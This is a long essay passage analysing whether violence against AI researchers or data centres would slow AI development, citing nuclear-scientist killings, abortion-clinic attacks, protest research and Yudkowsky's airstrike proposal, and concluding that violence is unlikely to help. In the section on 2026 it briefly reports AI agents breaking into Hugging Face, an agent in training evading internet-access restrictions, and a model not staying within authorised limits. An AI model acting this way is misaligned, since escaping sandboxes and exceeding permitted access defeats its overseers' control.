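Evidence from 2025 gives less support to the idea that killed scientists can be replaced. Israel killed at least 14 Iranian nuclear scientists in the June war, and members of their families also died. The Institute for Science and International Security judged in *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* that Iran had eventually coped with its earlier losses but would find these much harder to replace. This time Israel had killed many more people and had also destroyed records, equipment and buildings. The institute thought that, because the programme was so secret, perhaps only a few people had understood how all its parts fitted together.

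Other assessments are more cautious. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, said in Fox News' *Slain Iranian nuclear scientists raises alarm over uranium, expertise reaching black market* that the full effect of the killings was still unclear. He expected Iran to find replacements but thought the dead scientists' experience would be hard to recover and that fear might make their successors less willing to take part. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme* says that the killings disrupted research and recruitment, but that Iran has likely trained many other scientists.

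Before the June 2025 war, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months. Afterwards they put it at nine months to a year, according to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*. The war therefore seems to have delayed Iran by three to nine months. But the air strikes also destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants, so nobody can tell how much of the delay came from the deaths of scientists. The estimate had not changed by May 2026, after two months of a second war in which more scientists had died. The report suggests that the main obstacle to stopping Iran is its surviving stock of enriched uranium.

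Even if the killings did delay Iran, they are weak evidence that violence would slow AI. Israel wanted to stop one government from building a bomb, and no competitor would finish the bomb for that government if it fell behind. When an AI company falls behind, several competitors are still trying to build the same thing. Israel also had an air force and an intelligence service, and it was attacking a secret programme, whereas AI researchers have published much of what they know, and thousands of people across many countries can use it.

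### Attacks on abortion clinics

In the case with the most similar attackers, opponents of abortion in the United States carried out more than 300 arsons, bombings, acid attacks and murders between 1973 and 2003. *Aftershocks* (Jacobson and Royer, 2010) compared abortions, providers and births in the same counties before and after an attack.

The attacks reduced the number of providers in the affected counties by 6 to 9 per cent and the abortion rate by 8 to 9 per cent, and both remained lower for several years. In counties where someone had murdered a provider, the estimated declines were nearly ten times as large. Murders were so rare that this estimate is very imprecise, but it is evidence that violence can suppress an activity locally. The size of the decline did not depend on the amount of property damage, so fear probably explains more of the decline than the damage does.

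Jacobson and Royer estimated that increases in abortions in neighbouring counties offset about two-thirds of the decline, and could not rule out that they offset all of it. Births among women in the affected counties rose by about 1 per cent between seven and eleven months after an attack, which accounts for only a tenth of the fall in abortions there. In the long run, births did not change. They concluded that the attackers had mainly changed where abortions took place, although women had to travel further and clinic staff had to work in fear. The journal version, Jacobson and Royer (2011), reached the same conclusion.

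Their explanation is that women who want an abortion usually want it badly enough to travel to another clinic, which can provide the same service. They cite research by Gary Becker and Yona Rubinstein on Israeli buses, where the same thing seems to have happened after suicide bombings. Regular passengers did not change their habits in the long run, and some people took taxis instead.

Demand for AI should move even more easily. A customer whose chatbot stopped working could switch to another company's within minutes, and investors can move their money nearly as fast. Research teams are harder to move, so some local loss might last, but an attacker who fears extinction gains nothing if the work moves to another city.

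### Whether a short delay would be worth having

A defender of violence could accept all this and still argue that an attack only has to delay AI development, as did the LessWrong user who asked about violence in 2023. Tobey acknowledged that a government facing a hostile weapons programme might see even a delay as a victory if diplomacy has failed.

The objection is right that time is valuable, but its value depends on what people do with it. Suppose safety research and diplomacy together lower the extinction risk at a steady rate *r* per year. A delay of *t* years then lowers the risk by *r* × *t*. Suppose the attack also disrupts that useful work, reducing it by a fraction *f* for *T* years. This costs *r* × *f* × *T*. Even before counting the people it hurts, the attack helps only if

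*t* > *f* × *T*

An attack that delays AI by one week but disrupts safety work and diplomacy for a year gains time only if *f* is less than 1/52, or about 2 per cent. The rate *r* cancels out, so this threshold is the same however urgent the work is. A year's progress could easily fall by 2 per cent if legislators stopped meeting campaigners, or if a company kept outside safety researchers away for a few months. Nobody knows the real figure, but the burden is on the attacker to show that it would be smaller.

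The formula also leaves out the delay to safety research. Much of that research takes place inside the companies that build AI, because their staff have access to the newest models. Frightening those companies into stopping for a week would therefore stop much of the safety research too.

A short delay could matter a great deal if a dangerous system were about to be ready and the means of controlling it needed only a few more days. But an outsider would have no way of knowing this. An insider who knew could warn colleagues, regulators or the press, which would be far more likely to cause a delay than violence would.

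### Secrecy, haste and state protection

People who reject violence also predict that companies and governments would respond in ways that make AI more dangerous. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* lists many such responses. Companies would cite security to classify their research, cancel outside audits and weaken protection for whistleblowers. Leaders who feared for their lives would hurry to finish their work. Governments would treat AI safety as a security threat, and defence agencies would make decisions in private that legislators now debate in public. These predictions are untested, because no AI company has faced a sustained campaign of violence, and some are more likely than others.

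The prediction about secrecy has the best support. After several Iranian scientists were killed, the head of Iran's atomic agency, who had survived an attack, suggested that international nuclear inspectors had helped the killers. Tobey warned that Iran could refuse to identify its scientists to inspectors or let the two groups talk freely, and call this a safety measure. In 2015 Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, and the historian Abbas Milani argued that the killings were damaging the international cooperation needed to control nuclear dangers. They concluded that killing nuclear scientists makes it "harder, not easier" to reduce the threat of nuclear war (quoted in The National, 2025).

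Outside scrutiny of AI depends on similar cooperation. OpenAI let METR investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which is why METR could describe the break-in. A company that feared for its staff might be less willing to let strangers examine its systems and interview its employees. A company that had never wanted the scrutiny might also use that fear as an excuse.

Whether companies would hurry is much less clear. They already compete hard, and frightened people may not work faster and can be driven away. In a 2005 survey that Jacobson and Royer cite, 23 per cent of American abortion facilities reported that at least one staff member had resigned that year because of violence, harassment or intimidation. If AI researchers resigned at a similar rate, the work might slow a little. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* predicts that the most cautious researchers would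 avoid a field in which people associate safety with violence, leaving less careful people in charge. That is plausible, but the essay gives no evidence for it.

The violence against abortion clinics offers a precedent for state protection. In 1994 President Clinton signed a law that made it a federal crime to block access to them. Governments have stronger reasons to protect AI companies, because they regard AI as important to their economies and armed forces. A government that takes charge of protecting the research might also come to see it as a military asset, and become less willing to limit it or discuss it with other countries. That could hinder safety in a way that guards and police alone would not. But closer state control could also slow the work, for example by restricting who may do it and where, so the overall effect is uncertain.

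### What did slow AI in 2026

Companies slowed some of their work in 2026, but they cited safety problems in their own systems as the reason. There is no public evidence that the attack on Altman's home delayed any model.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company paused part of the training that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). In September an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with any testing or use that let them operate software tools. The company said it would resume training only when it was confident it had added enough safeguards. Later that month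 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These decisions probably delayed OpenAI longer than any attacker could have. They also gave its engineers a chance to fix the fault, whereas an attack would have left it in place and distracted them.

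But when one company pauses, its competitors can also replace its work. Anthropic had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer, yet it launched a new model on 22 September, and Google announced one on 30 September. These launches show that the industry kept moving while one of its leaders held back, but not that either company took advantage of OpenAI's difficulties, since both must have done most of the work on these models earlier. In November, Pachocki proposed a common ceiling on capability to deal with this problem, since a company loses less by stopping if its competitors stop as well.

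Employees of AI companies also made a public appeal in the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They are harder to dismiss as ignorant or hostile than outside critics. However, the letter does not bind their employers, and a company can replace an employee who resigns in protest as easily as any other.

State laws do bind the companies, but they require less. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. Neither law limits how capable a model may become. The laws may still slow a careless company, because an embarrassing report gives regulators and customers a reason to intervene.

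Local opposition to data centres has had more direct effects. Data Center Watch, a research project that follows these disputes, counted $64 billion of American projects that local opponents helped block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. Most of that total was for projects that were delayed rather than blocked, and a developer who loses in one town can apply in another. Opposition can also fail, as it did in Indianapolis. Many opponents object mainly to the effects on their own neighbourhood and would be satisfied if the data centre were built elsewhere.

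Even a national ban on new data centres wouldn't stop AI development abroad. When supporters of such a ban asked Yudkowsky for his opinion, he said that a superintelligence could kill Americans just as easily from a data centre in another country. They later added a rule against exporting AI chips to countries without similar regulations, but an attack can't be amended in this way to cover other countries.

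A national government could make every company in its territory slow down at once, but President Donald Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". While that remains the policy, a company that pauses has to expect its American competitors to continue, which makes long pauses unlikely. Campaigners can still try to change the policy through Congress, the states and elections.

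## What violence does to a cause

Campaigners who want governments to limit AI need support from voters and legislators. Opponents of violence usually assume that an attack would turn those people against the cause, and research on other movements provides some evidence for this. But that research is about rebel armies, terrorist groups and riots, and it includes a few results that campaigners seldom mention.

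### Violent and nonviolent campaigns

The best-known evidence that nonviolent resistance works better than violence comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who expected to find the opposite. When Chenoweth took up a fellowship at Harvard in 2006, the history of terrorism, civil war and revolution seemed to show that only armed force achieved major political change, according to Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social, political change* (2019). Nobody had tested this systematically, so Chenoweth and a colleague, Maria Stephan, set out to do so.

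Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nearly all were attempts to bring down a government, end a foreign occupation or win independence for a territory. A campaign counted as a success if it reached its stated goal within two years of ending and had a visible effect on the result. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time, and violent ones 26 per cent.

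"Why Civil Resistance Works" offers two main explanations for why nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones. More people are willing to join a peaceful campaign, and a government that shoots unarmed protesters risks losing its own supporters. Among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, nonviolent ones were more than six times as likely to succeed fully. The paper also predicted that nonviolence would make soldiers and police more likely to change sides, but its test found no significant effect. The evidence that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often is therefore stronger than the evidence for why they do.

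The data may overstate how often nonviolent campaigns succeed. Stephan and Chenoweth asked experts to look for missing failures, but they admit that peaceful campaigns that a government crushed at the start may never have been recorded. It would take many missing failures to close the gap, though. If the data included 100 nonviolent campaigns, 53 of them successful, there would have to be about 104 unrecorded failures to bring the success rate down to 26 per cent, the rate for violent campaigns. The list of violent campaigns also leaves out small failures, because most of it comes from a database of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths.

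A bigger problem is that these campaigns had different aims from a campaign for laws and treaties on AI. Stephan and Chenoweth left out major campaigns for social and economic reform, such as the American civil rights movement, which an AI campaign resembles more than it does an uprising. Public sympathy probably matters at least as much to people who have to persuade a legislature as to people trying to overthrow a dictator, but that is an inference, and the figures of 53 and 26 per cent do not measure it.

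### Terrorist groups and their demands

Attacking AI researchers would be closer to terrorism than to civil war. Abrahms (2006) studied the 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001 and found that they had achieved three of their 42 policy objectives, or 7 per cent. Two of those three belonged to Hezbollah, which wanted foreign forces out of southern Lebanon. AI researchers are civilians, and the groups that attacked civilians more often than military targets consistently failed, whatever their demands.

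Other scholars had judged terrorism more effective. Robert Pape, who studied suicide attacks between 1980 and 2003, linked six of eleven campaigns to significant policy changes by the governments they targeted. Abrahms objected that ten of the eleven were against the same three countries, and that Pape had counted minor concessions as victories. One such concession was Israel's release of a single Hamas leader from prison while it was imprisoning or killing many other militants.

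Abrahms's success rate of 7 per cent may be too low, because his list could not include groups that had won and disbanded before 2001. Some of the groups on it also wanted things that hardly any method could have achieved, such as the destruction of Israel. So the gap between that rate and the 53 per cent for nonviolent campaigns does not show that peaceful methods work seven or eight times as well.

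His explanation for the failures draws on a theory from social psychology that people judge what an opponent wants by what the opponent does. If a group kills civilians, the public concludes that the group wants to destroy them and sees no point in making concessions. Someone who attacked a researcher in the hope of getting an AI treaty would have the same problem. People would conclude that the attacker wanted AI researchers dead, and a legislator who supported the treaty soon afterward might seem to be giving in to the attacker.

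Terrorism often wins attention, which Abrahms deliberately left out of his measure. In 1969 the United Nations General Assembly recognised the "inalienable rights" of the Palestinian people three months after Palestinian militants hijacked an American airliner. The Assembly invited Yasser Arafat to address it 18 months after Palestinian terrorists killed eleven Israeli athletes at the Munich Olympics. A cause that nobody has heard of might gain from such notoriety. But by April 2026 campaigners needed trust more than attention, because the idea that AI could kill everyone had already appeared in newspapers, a much-discussed book and a statement signed by the heads of the leading companies.

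### Riots and elections

The effect of riots on voters is hard to measure because places that have riots differ from places that don't. Omar Wasow, a political scientist who studied Black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s, used the weather to address this problem. People are less likely to riot in the rain, so unexpected rain affects which places have riots, a little like a coin toss. Wasow found that violent protests in 1968 moved white voters towards the Republicans, who campaigned on law and order. *Do protests work?*, a critical review of studies that use this kind of natural experiment, rates the quality of this evidence as medium. Wasow also found that nonviolent protests helped the Democrats, but he had no natural experiment for that result, and the review rates the quality of that evidence as low.

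The rainfall method can give misleading results. Neighbouring counties get much the same weather, so a researcher who treats them as separate cases will be too confident. One study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests found that rain during the protest period predicted how people later voted. But rain about a month before the protests began predicted it nearly as well, and six of the nine comparison periods gave a statistically significant result. Either rainfall was correlated with something else that affected voting, or the study's margin of error was too small.

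The evidence for peaceful protest is stronger. Where it rained on the 2009 Tea Party rallies against taxes and government spending, the Republican vote was about one percentage point lower at a later election. The review combined this with results on Earth Day in 1970 and the Women's March in 2017, and found an average gain of about 1.6 points. When it added Wasow's result on violent protest, the average fell to about 1.1 points and was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that violent and peaceful protests have different effects, but only one of the pooled studies examined violence. The reviewer disclosed having donated to PauseAI's American branch and hoping to find that protests work.

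The best counterexample is the Los Angeles riot of 1992, which began after a jury acquitted police officers who had beaten Rodney King, a Black motorist. Scientific American's *The Problem with Protesting Violence with Violence* mentions that a historian cited a study of the riot to dispute the claim that violent protest fails. The study, by Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands, compared local votes on public spending before and after the riot. Support for liberal policies rose, probably because the riot led more Black and white residents to vote.

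Wasow and Enos could both be right. Wasow looked at voters across many counties, most of whom saw the riots on television, if at all. Enos and his co-authors looked at people who lived in or near Los Angeles and were more likely to know what the rioters were angry about. Their result refutes the claim that violence always causes a backlash, but it gives little support for attacking a researcher. A riot shows that thousands of people share a grievance, which may lead some of their neighbours to vote about it, while an attack by one man shows only that he is angry.

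Reviews of this research are cautious. Chenoweth (2023), in *The Role of Violence in Nonviolent Resistance*, concluded that organised armed violence seems to make an otherwise peaceful movement less likely to succeed, while the effects of unarmed violence by crowds are less clear. *The Consequences of Violent and Nonviolent Black Lives Matter Protests* (2024) calls the evidence on whether violence helps or harms a movement inconclusive. Violence draws attention to a movement but also makes people fear disorder.

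Researchers also disagree about how violence affects the people who take part. Benjamin Case, a critic of the research on nonviolence, argues that violent protest need not drive supporters away and that rioters can come out of a riot feeling more powerful. *Responses to critiques of nonviolence* (2022) replies that nonviolent action can also make participants feel more powerful. It also questions whether Case's comparison of riots with ordinary American demonstrations was fair, because such demonstrations may be too conventional to count as nonviolent action. Neither side's argument covers someone who acts alone, because he has no fellow participants to encourage.

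### What onlookers say in experiments

Psychologists can avoid some of these problems by controlling what people read. In a typical experiment, one group reads about a movement that uses peaceful methods, another reads about the same movement using violence, and both say how willing they are to support it. *Social movement strategy (nonviolent vs. violent) and the garnering of third-party support* (Orazani, Tabri and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 such results from 4,598 people. People were more willing to support the movement when it was peaceful (*d* = 0.25).

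*d* is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. A *d* of 0.25 is a real difference but not a large one. If people's answers follow a bell curve, it means that the average person who read about the peaceful movement was more supportive than about 60 per cent of those who read about the violent one.

This figure compares peaceful methods with violent ones, so it doesn't show whether peaceful methods gained support or violent methods lost it. Showing that requires a control group that reads about neither, which most of the experiments lacked. In the experiments that had one, peaceful methods raised people's willingness to help by 0.17, but the *p*-value was 0.09, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Violent methods changed it by −0.03.

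People who cite the study often miss this distinction. In the debate after the attack on Altman's home, one LessWrong member gave the effect of nonviolent protest as 0.25 and the effect of violent protest as −0.04, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.19 to 0.12. That interval is compatible with a modest loss of support, no change or a small gain. The experiments detected no effect of violence on support, but they proved neither that violence causes a backlash nor that it is harmless.

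The analysis is limited as evidence about attacks on people for two other reasons. Orazani and colleagues counted property damage as violence, so their figures combine attacks on people with sabotage. They also found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones, which suggests that some weaker results were never published.

A single experiment by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg gives clearer evidence of a backlash. In *Does Violent Protest Backfire?*, they asked 800 people to respond to a scenario based on recent clashes between white nationalists and anti-racist protesters. When the anti-racists used violence, people thought them less reasonable, identified with them less and supported them less, and support for the white nationalists rose. Attacks on AI researchers could presumably win AI companies some sympathy too, since violence did so even for white nationalists.

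People seem more willing to forgive a movement's violence when nonviolence has already failed. Orazani, Wohl and Leidner, in *Third Parties Are Supportive of Social Movement's Use of Violence*, ran four experiments with about 460 people in each. In the first three, which described imaginary movements in Bhutan and Britain, people were more willing to support violence if they had read that the movement turned to it after nonviolence failed. This might encourage someone who thinks peaceful campaigning on AI is hopeless, but the finding would apply only if the public agreed that it had failed. It also gives everyone else a reason to worry about what will happen if legislatures ignore peaceful campaigners for a decade.

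### Radical flanks

A movement's extreme members can change how people see its moderate ones. Sociologists call this the *radical flank effect*. Extremists may make the whole movement look dangerous, or make the moderates look sensible by comparison.

In separate experiments using descriptions of the animal rights and climate movements, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg found that people supported a moderate group more when they also read about a radical group in the same movement. Extreme tactics, such as destroying property or using violence, produced this effect, but extreme demands did not. The moderates were described the same way in each case, but people saw them as less radical when they were presented alongside the radicals. This is evidence against the claim that violence can only hurt the cause it is meant to serve.

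Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, reports a similar effect from tactics that injure nobody. In an article for Waging Nonviolence, it says that shocking acts such as throwing soup at paintings can increase support for more moderate groups with the same aim. It also lists nonviolent tactics among the three most important factors in a movement's success. If acts that injure nobody are enough to create the contrast, even someone who cares only about results has no need for violence.

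The contrast also depends on the public seeing two separate groups. In an experiment, the researcher tells people which group did what, but after the attack on Altman's home, news reports described the accused man's posts on PauseAI's forum, and Garry Tan called him a member. A reader who remembers only that "an anti-AI activist" attacked someone will not think better of PauseAI by comparison.

Many people have never heard of a campaign against extinction from AI. If the first thing they hear about it is that one of its supporters tried to burn down a house, moderates will have a hard time changing that impression. One commenter on *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* doubted that moderates would suffer. He argued that violent campaigners would probably form their own faction, as the most radical environmentalists did, and that those radicals have had little effect on mainstream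 climate campaigning. He may be right about climate, but that movement is old and very large, and most people already have an opinion of it.

### What the objections leave standing

Many researchers would rather not publish a paper showing that violence works, and reviewers may be reluctant to approve one. One reader of *Protest movements*, a post about research on protest, pointed out that a useless tactic will produce plenty of statistically significant results if enough people study it. At the usual threshold, 1,000 studies of a tactic with no effect would yield about 50 significant results. He also thought that people surveyed about protest tend to give the answers they think the researcher wants. These are good reasons to doubt small effects in experiments. They matter less for Stephan and Chenoweth's results, because whether a government fell doesn't depend on what people tell an interviewer.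 The Los Angeles study also appeared in a leading political science journal, so contrary results do get published.

Another objection is that experiments leave out fear. A person who reads about an imaginary movement has nothing to lose by disapproving of it, but real violent groups can frighten people into silence or make a government give in to end the violence. Attacks on abortion clinics, for example, drove some providers away. But such a threat works only if the target believes that the violence will continue until it gives in and stop once it does. A man acting alone can't promise either, because he will probably be in prison and has no control over the next attacker. A company therefore gains nothing by conceding to him.

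Readers of Yudkowsky's essay of April 2026 also cited successful revolutions. The American revolutionaries won a war against Britain, and the Bolsheviks seized power in Russia and held it for seven decades. About a quarter of the violent campaigns in Stephan and Chenoweth's data also succeeded. But those campaigns had armies, and the revolutionaries wanted to take power for themselves. People who want to stop dangerous AI need many governments to cooperate with one another, including some, such as China's, that would be hostile to a violent movement.

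The biggest problem is that almost none of this research is about lone attackers. Stephan and Chenoweth studied campaigns with recognisable leaders and a sustained series of actions, and Abrahms studied organisations that had been active for decades on average. The closest research I know of on single acts of violence is on assassinations of heads of state, but these are too different from the killing of a company's employee for that research to settle much.

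These objections show that violence can work and does not always produce a backlash. Still, mass campaigns for political change have done better without weapons, and groups that mainly attack civilians have rarely got the policies they demanded. Onlookers also modestly prefer peaceful movements to violent ones. A lone attacker has the disadvantages of a violent group without its numbers or its ability to bargain, so he is unlikely to do better, though this is an inference from other cases that nobody has tested.

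### After the April attack

Nobody seems to have published a poll comparing support for limits on AI, or opinions of the groups that campaign for them, just before and just after the attack on Altman's home. There is also no good evidence on whether the attack made people more willing to excuse violence. The approving comments on social media do not show that it did, because we don't know what the same people would have written a month earlier.

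Ellis and colleagues reported in July that violent threats against AI companies were rising. The attack could have inspired some of the threats, or the same anger about AI could have caused both the attack and the threats.

The clearest reported harm to the movement was distraction. Holly Elmore was on her way to Washington that week for a peaceful demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress. When her plane landed, reporters wanted to know about the man who had attacked Altman's house. She told Goldman that she had alternated between work she was proud of and commenting on "this horrible event", and that people had smeared her group by linking it to the attack. She has an interest in presenting her group as a victim, but the week probably did go worse than she had planned.

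Valerie Sizemore told Goldman that some members of Stop AI were also anxious about being associated with the attack. The previous year, one of the group's founders had allegedly assaulted another leader during an internal dispute, reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence, and disappeared. Goldman writes that the group lost its momentum after that. This is better evidence that violence damages a cause than anything from April, although losing a founder would hurt a small group whatever the reason.

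The movement also got some publicity. Goldman's article told readers of a business magazine, who may not have heard of either group, how both began and what they want. But the headline described them as "facing questions after the attack", which is not how a campaign would choose to be introduced. Elmore makes the hopeful prediction that people will get better at telling peaceful activists from violent ones as they learn more about AI.

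*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, published before the attack, made much more pessimistic predictions. The public record so far supports few of them.

| Prediction | What has happened since April 2026 |
|---|---|
| A single act of violence would permanently brand the whole movement as extremist. | Critics blamed the movement within days, but AI companies' own employees have since made a public appeal for a slower pace. |
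| Politicians would cancel meetings and avoid campaigners. | No public case has come to light. |
| Governments would use the violence to justify wide surveillance. | Police looked for one possible accomplice. There is no public evidence that they are monitoring campaign groups. |
| Payment companies, web hosts and venues would cut off safety organisations. | No public case has come to light. |
| Companies would shut out people who sympathise with safety concerns. | OpenAI let METR investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face a few months later. |

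Some of these things could have happened without anyone reporting them. A legislator could drop a meeting without announcing it, and companies don't publish their security arrangements, so outsiders can't tell how much they have tightened them. The closest thing to an official reaction against the movement was the federal prosecutor's remark about possible domestic terrorism charges, which concerned one defendant.

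The prediction that violence would permanently disgrace the cause looks too strong. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a shared limit on AI capability, which is close to what campaigners had been asking for. The attack doesn't seem to have contributed to his proposal, and we can't tell whether more politicians would have joined him without it.

It was also a mild test, because nobody was hurt. The history of abortion in the United States suggests what a death might do. In 1993 an opponent of abortion murdered a doctor who provided it, and the next year Congress passed a law to protect clinics. Blockades had also helped bring about the law, which restricts them as well as violence, so people who only sat in front of a clinic door now risked federal charges. Stop AI has similarly blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. If someone killed an AI researcher and Congress responded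 with a similar law, it would also punish peaceful protesters who block entrances.

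## State force, sabotage and nonviolent protest

Most campaigners who reject violence against AI developers want governments to stop the developers instead. Governments enforce laws with police, prisons and sometimes armies, so critics accuse the campaigners of wanting violence after all. Campaigners also disagree with each other about protest that breaks the law but hurts nobody.

### A ban with an airstrike behind it

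The accusation goes back to Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* on 29 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute had just published a letter asking for a six-month pause. Yudkowsky thought a pause was better than nothing, but he did not sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Under his proposal, governments would shut down the big clusters of GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI models, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power that anyone could use to train a model, and lower the cap as training methods became more efficient.

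Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, other countries should fear a war with it less than a breach of the ban, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He added that diplomats should treat preventing extinction by AI as more important than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of such an exchange. He did not say in the article what countries should try before an airstrike. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) used North Korea as an example and wrote that the great powers should warn it plainly, try diplomacy, and strike with conventional weapons only if diplomacy failed.

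Critics claimed that he had called for "bombing" or "nuking" data centres, but neither phrase is in the article. Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, was closer to how he ranked the two dangers, though it would confuse readers who didn't know that he expected advanced AI to kill everyone. Two days after publication, he explained that he had meant a nuclear exchange started by the other country and that he still opposed any first use of nuclear weapons.

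His complaint about the first misquotation is reasonable, though it can look pedantic because an airstrike is a kind of bombing. The short version leaves out the treaty and the governments, so it sounds like advice to anyone who wants to attack a data centre. He was less convincing when he said that his meaning would be clear from any plain reading. Some readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people worry about extinction, took the passage as a threat to bomb nuclear-armed countries that trained large models. The passage does allow for that, since the rogue data centre might be in a nuclear-armed country.

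In an unscripted conversation before the article, he did imagine the United States and China signing a treaty under which both would use nuclear weapons to enforce a ban. When someone reminded him of the remark, he said he had forgotten it and had been picturing a world that had somehow survived, not proposing a policy. He recanted and apologised.

The risk of war worth accepting to enforce a ban depends on the risk of extinction. Suppose a data centre has a 10 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people, and a strike would remove that danger but might start a nuclear war that killed half of them. That is 800 million expected deaths from the data centre, so the strike saves lives in expectation only if the chance of war is below 20 per cent. If the extinction risk is 1 per cent, the limit falls to 2 per cent. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a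 war, but neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons. If the target were in China, nobody could say with confidence that the chance of war would be below either limit.

The legality of such a strike is also doubtful. One reader of Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a copy of the *TIME* article with his later notes, knew of no treaty that allows force against a country that has neither signed it nor attacked a member. Yudkowsky had cited Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent. The reader thought that strike was the right decision but broke international law, and the United Nations Security Council unanimously condemned it. Some historians also think it pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger secret nuclear programme.

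The Security Council can authorise force against any country, whatever treaties it has signed, but any of its five permanent members can veto this. A strike on North Korea could therefore be lawful if none of them vetoed it, while a strike on an American or Chinese data centre almost certainly could not. Another reader asked whether supporters would back bombing an American data centre if China and Russia accepted the ban and the United States refused. One supporter said yes, and compared the situation to the United States building a supervirus after the rest of the world had begged it to stop. That answer is consistent, but it contradicts the claim that the ban relies only on lawful force.

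### Force that people can avoid

In the 2026 essay, Yudkowsky argued that a government's force differs from other violence because people can learn how to avoid it. In a well-run country, he wrote, force comes from a few licensed sources, and even people who aren't very clever can learn the rules, such as that nobody will shoot them if they pay their taxes. The rules may still be unjust. A peasant who has to hand over two-thirds of the harvest is badly off, but at least knows how to keep the soldiers away. State force can do the same physical harm as an attack by strangers, but people can live and plan under known rules in a way they can't under the threat of such attacks.

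He wants a ban on superintelligence to work the same way. His organisation's draft treaty would gather the specialised chips into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. Altman would then have to fear force only from his national, state and local governments, as he does now, and could avoid it by not building a superintelligence. The ban would forbid most people very little that they are allowed to do now. Governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without a world dictatorship, which some people in the 1940s thought was the only way to stop every country from getting them. Yudkowsky thinks governments could do the same for AI.

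In his notes of March 2023, he had used the example of laws that restrict house-building. He thinks these laws are wrong and ultimately backed by force, but he doesn't endorse shooting a city councillor who enforces them. A gunman who said that the councillor had been violent first would be misusing the word "violent". Three years later, someone fired at a councillor's front door in Indianapolis after a decision about a data centre.

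### Older reasons for leaving force to the state

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that where everyone decides for themselves what their safety requires, even peaceable people attack first out of fear. His remedy was to hand that judgement to a sovereign. By the same reasoning, if people who fear extinction may attack researchers whenever they think it necessary, researchers have a reason to strike first. Hobbes did allow a person to resist someone who is trying to kill him, and he thought subjects owed obedience only while the sovereign could protect them.

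John Locke, writing later in the century, thought everyone naturally has a right to punish wrongdoers but judges badly in their own case, so people are better off giving that right to a government. He made an exception for emergencies, in which a person may kill a highwayman who attacks him, because no court can restore his life. The exception doesn't cover killing a robber who no longer poses a threat, because the victim can go to law. It supports the stakes argument in one respect, since no court could compensate anyone for extinction. But it also requires that there be no time to appeal to the law, and people who fear AI have been doing so for several years.

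The best-known definition of the state comes from a 1919 lecture by the German sociologist Max Weber, who defined it as the community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. By "legitimate" he meant that people accept the claim, whether or not they are right to. His definition describes what states do, so it can't show on its own that private violence is wrong.

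Weber's account was descriptive, but Fishback makes a moral argument in *Great Expectations*. Protecting people's rights always harms some innocent people, because courts sometimes convict the wrong person and wars kill bystanders. Fishback thinks a society should spread this risk as equally as possible, so how much risk you may impose on others depends on how much you can expect them to impose on you. Most people are also bad at violence because they are untrained and unused to the stress. Societies therefore train professionals, and everyone else gives up most of their claim to use defensive force in return for protection. As a result, fewer people are harmed by criminals or incompetent defenders.

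On this account, citizens owe restraint only while they can reasonably expect protection, and people whom the state neglects have a stronger claim to defend themselves. Someone who fears extinction might say that the state is neglecting him by letting AI companies carry on, but Fishback is concerned with states that don't protect everyone equally, and if AI threatens everyone, it threatens the researchers and their children too. A stronger objection is that Fishback thinks nobody can justify violent resistance where political rights give citizens a reasonable chance of changing the law, because it escalates, kills bystanders and damages the institutions that best protect rights.

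His argument is weaker for people who can't vote in the country the danger comes from. If an American company built a machine that killed humanity, a woman in Kenya would die along with everyone else, but she can't vote for Congress. She can press her own government to raise the matter with the US government, though this gives her much less influence than a Californian has. The other objections to violence still apply in her case, and an attack would be no more likely to save her than to save anyone else.

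### Whether the distinction is real

A reader from Germany, responding to the *TIME* article, could not understand why some people don't see violence by the authorities as violence. The reader argued that a person shot by the police is just as dead if the shooting was legal, and mentioned Breonna Taylor, whom police killed in her own home in Kentucky in 2020, and the American bombing of Vietnam. German history, the reader said, had made it hard to find legality reassuring. The reader also thought that anyone who wants a treaty to work must support force to back it up, and gave Yudkowsky credit for saying so.

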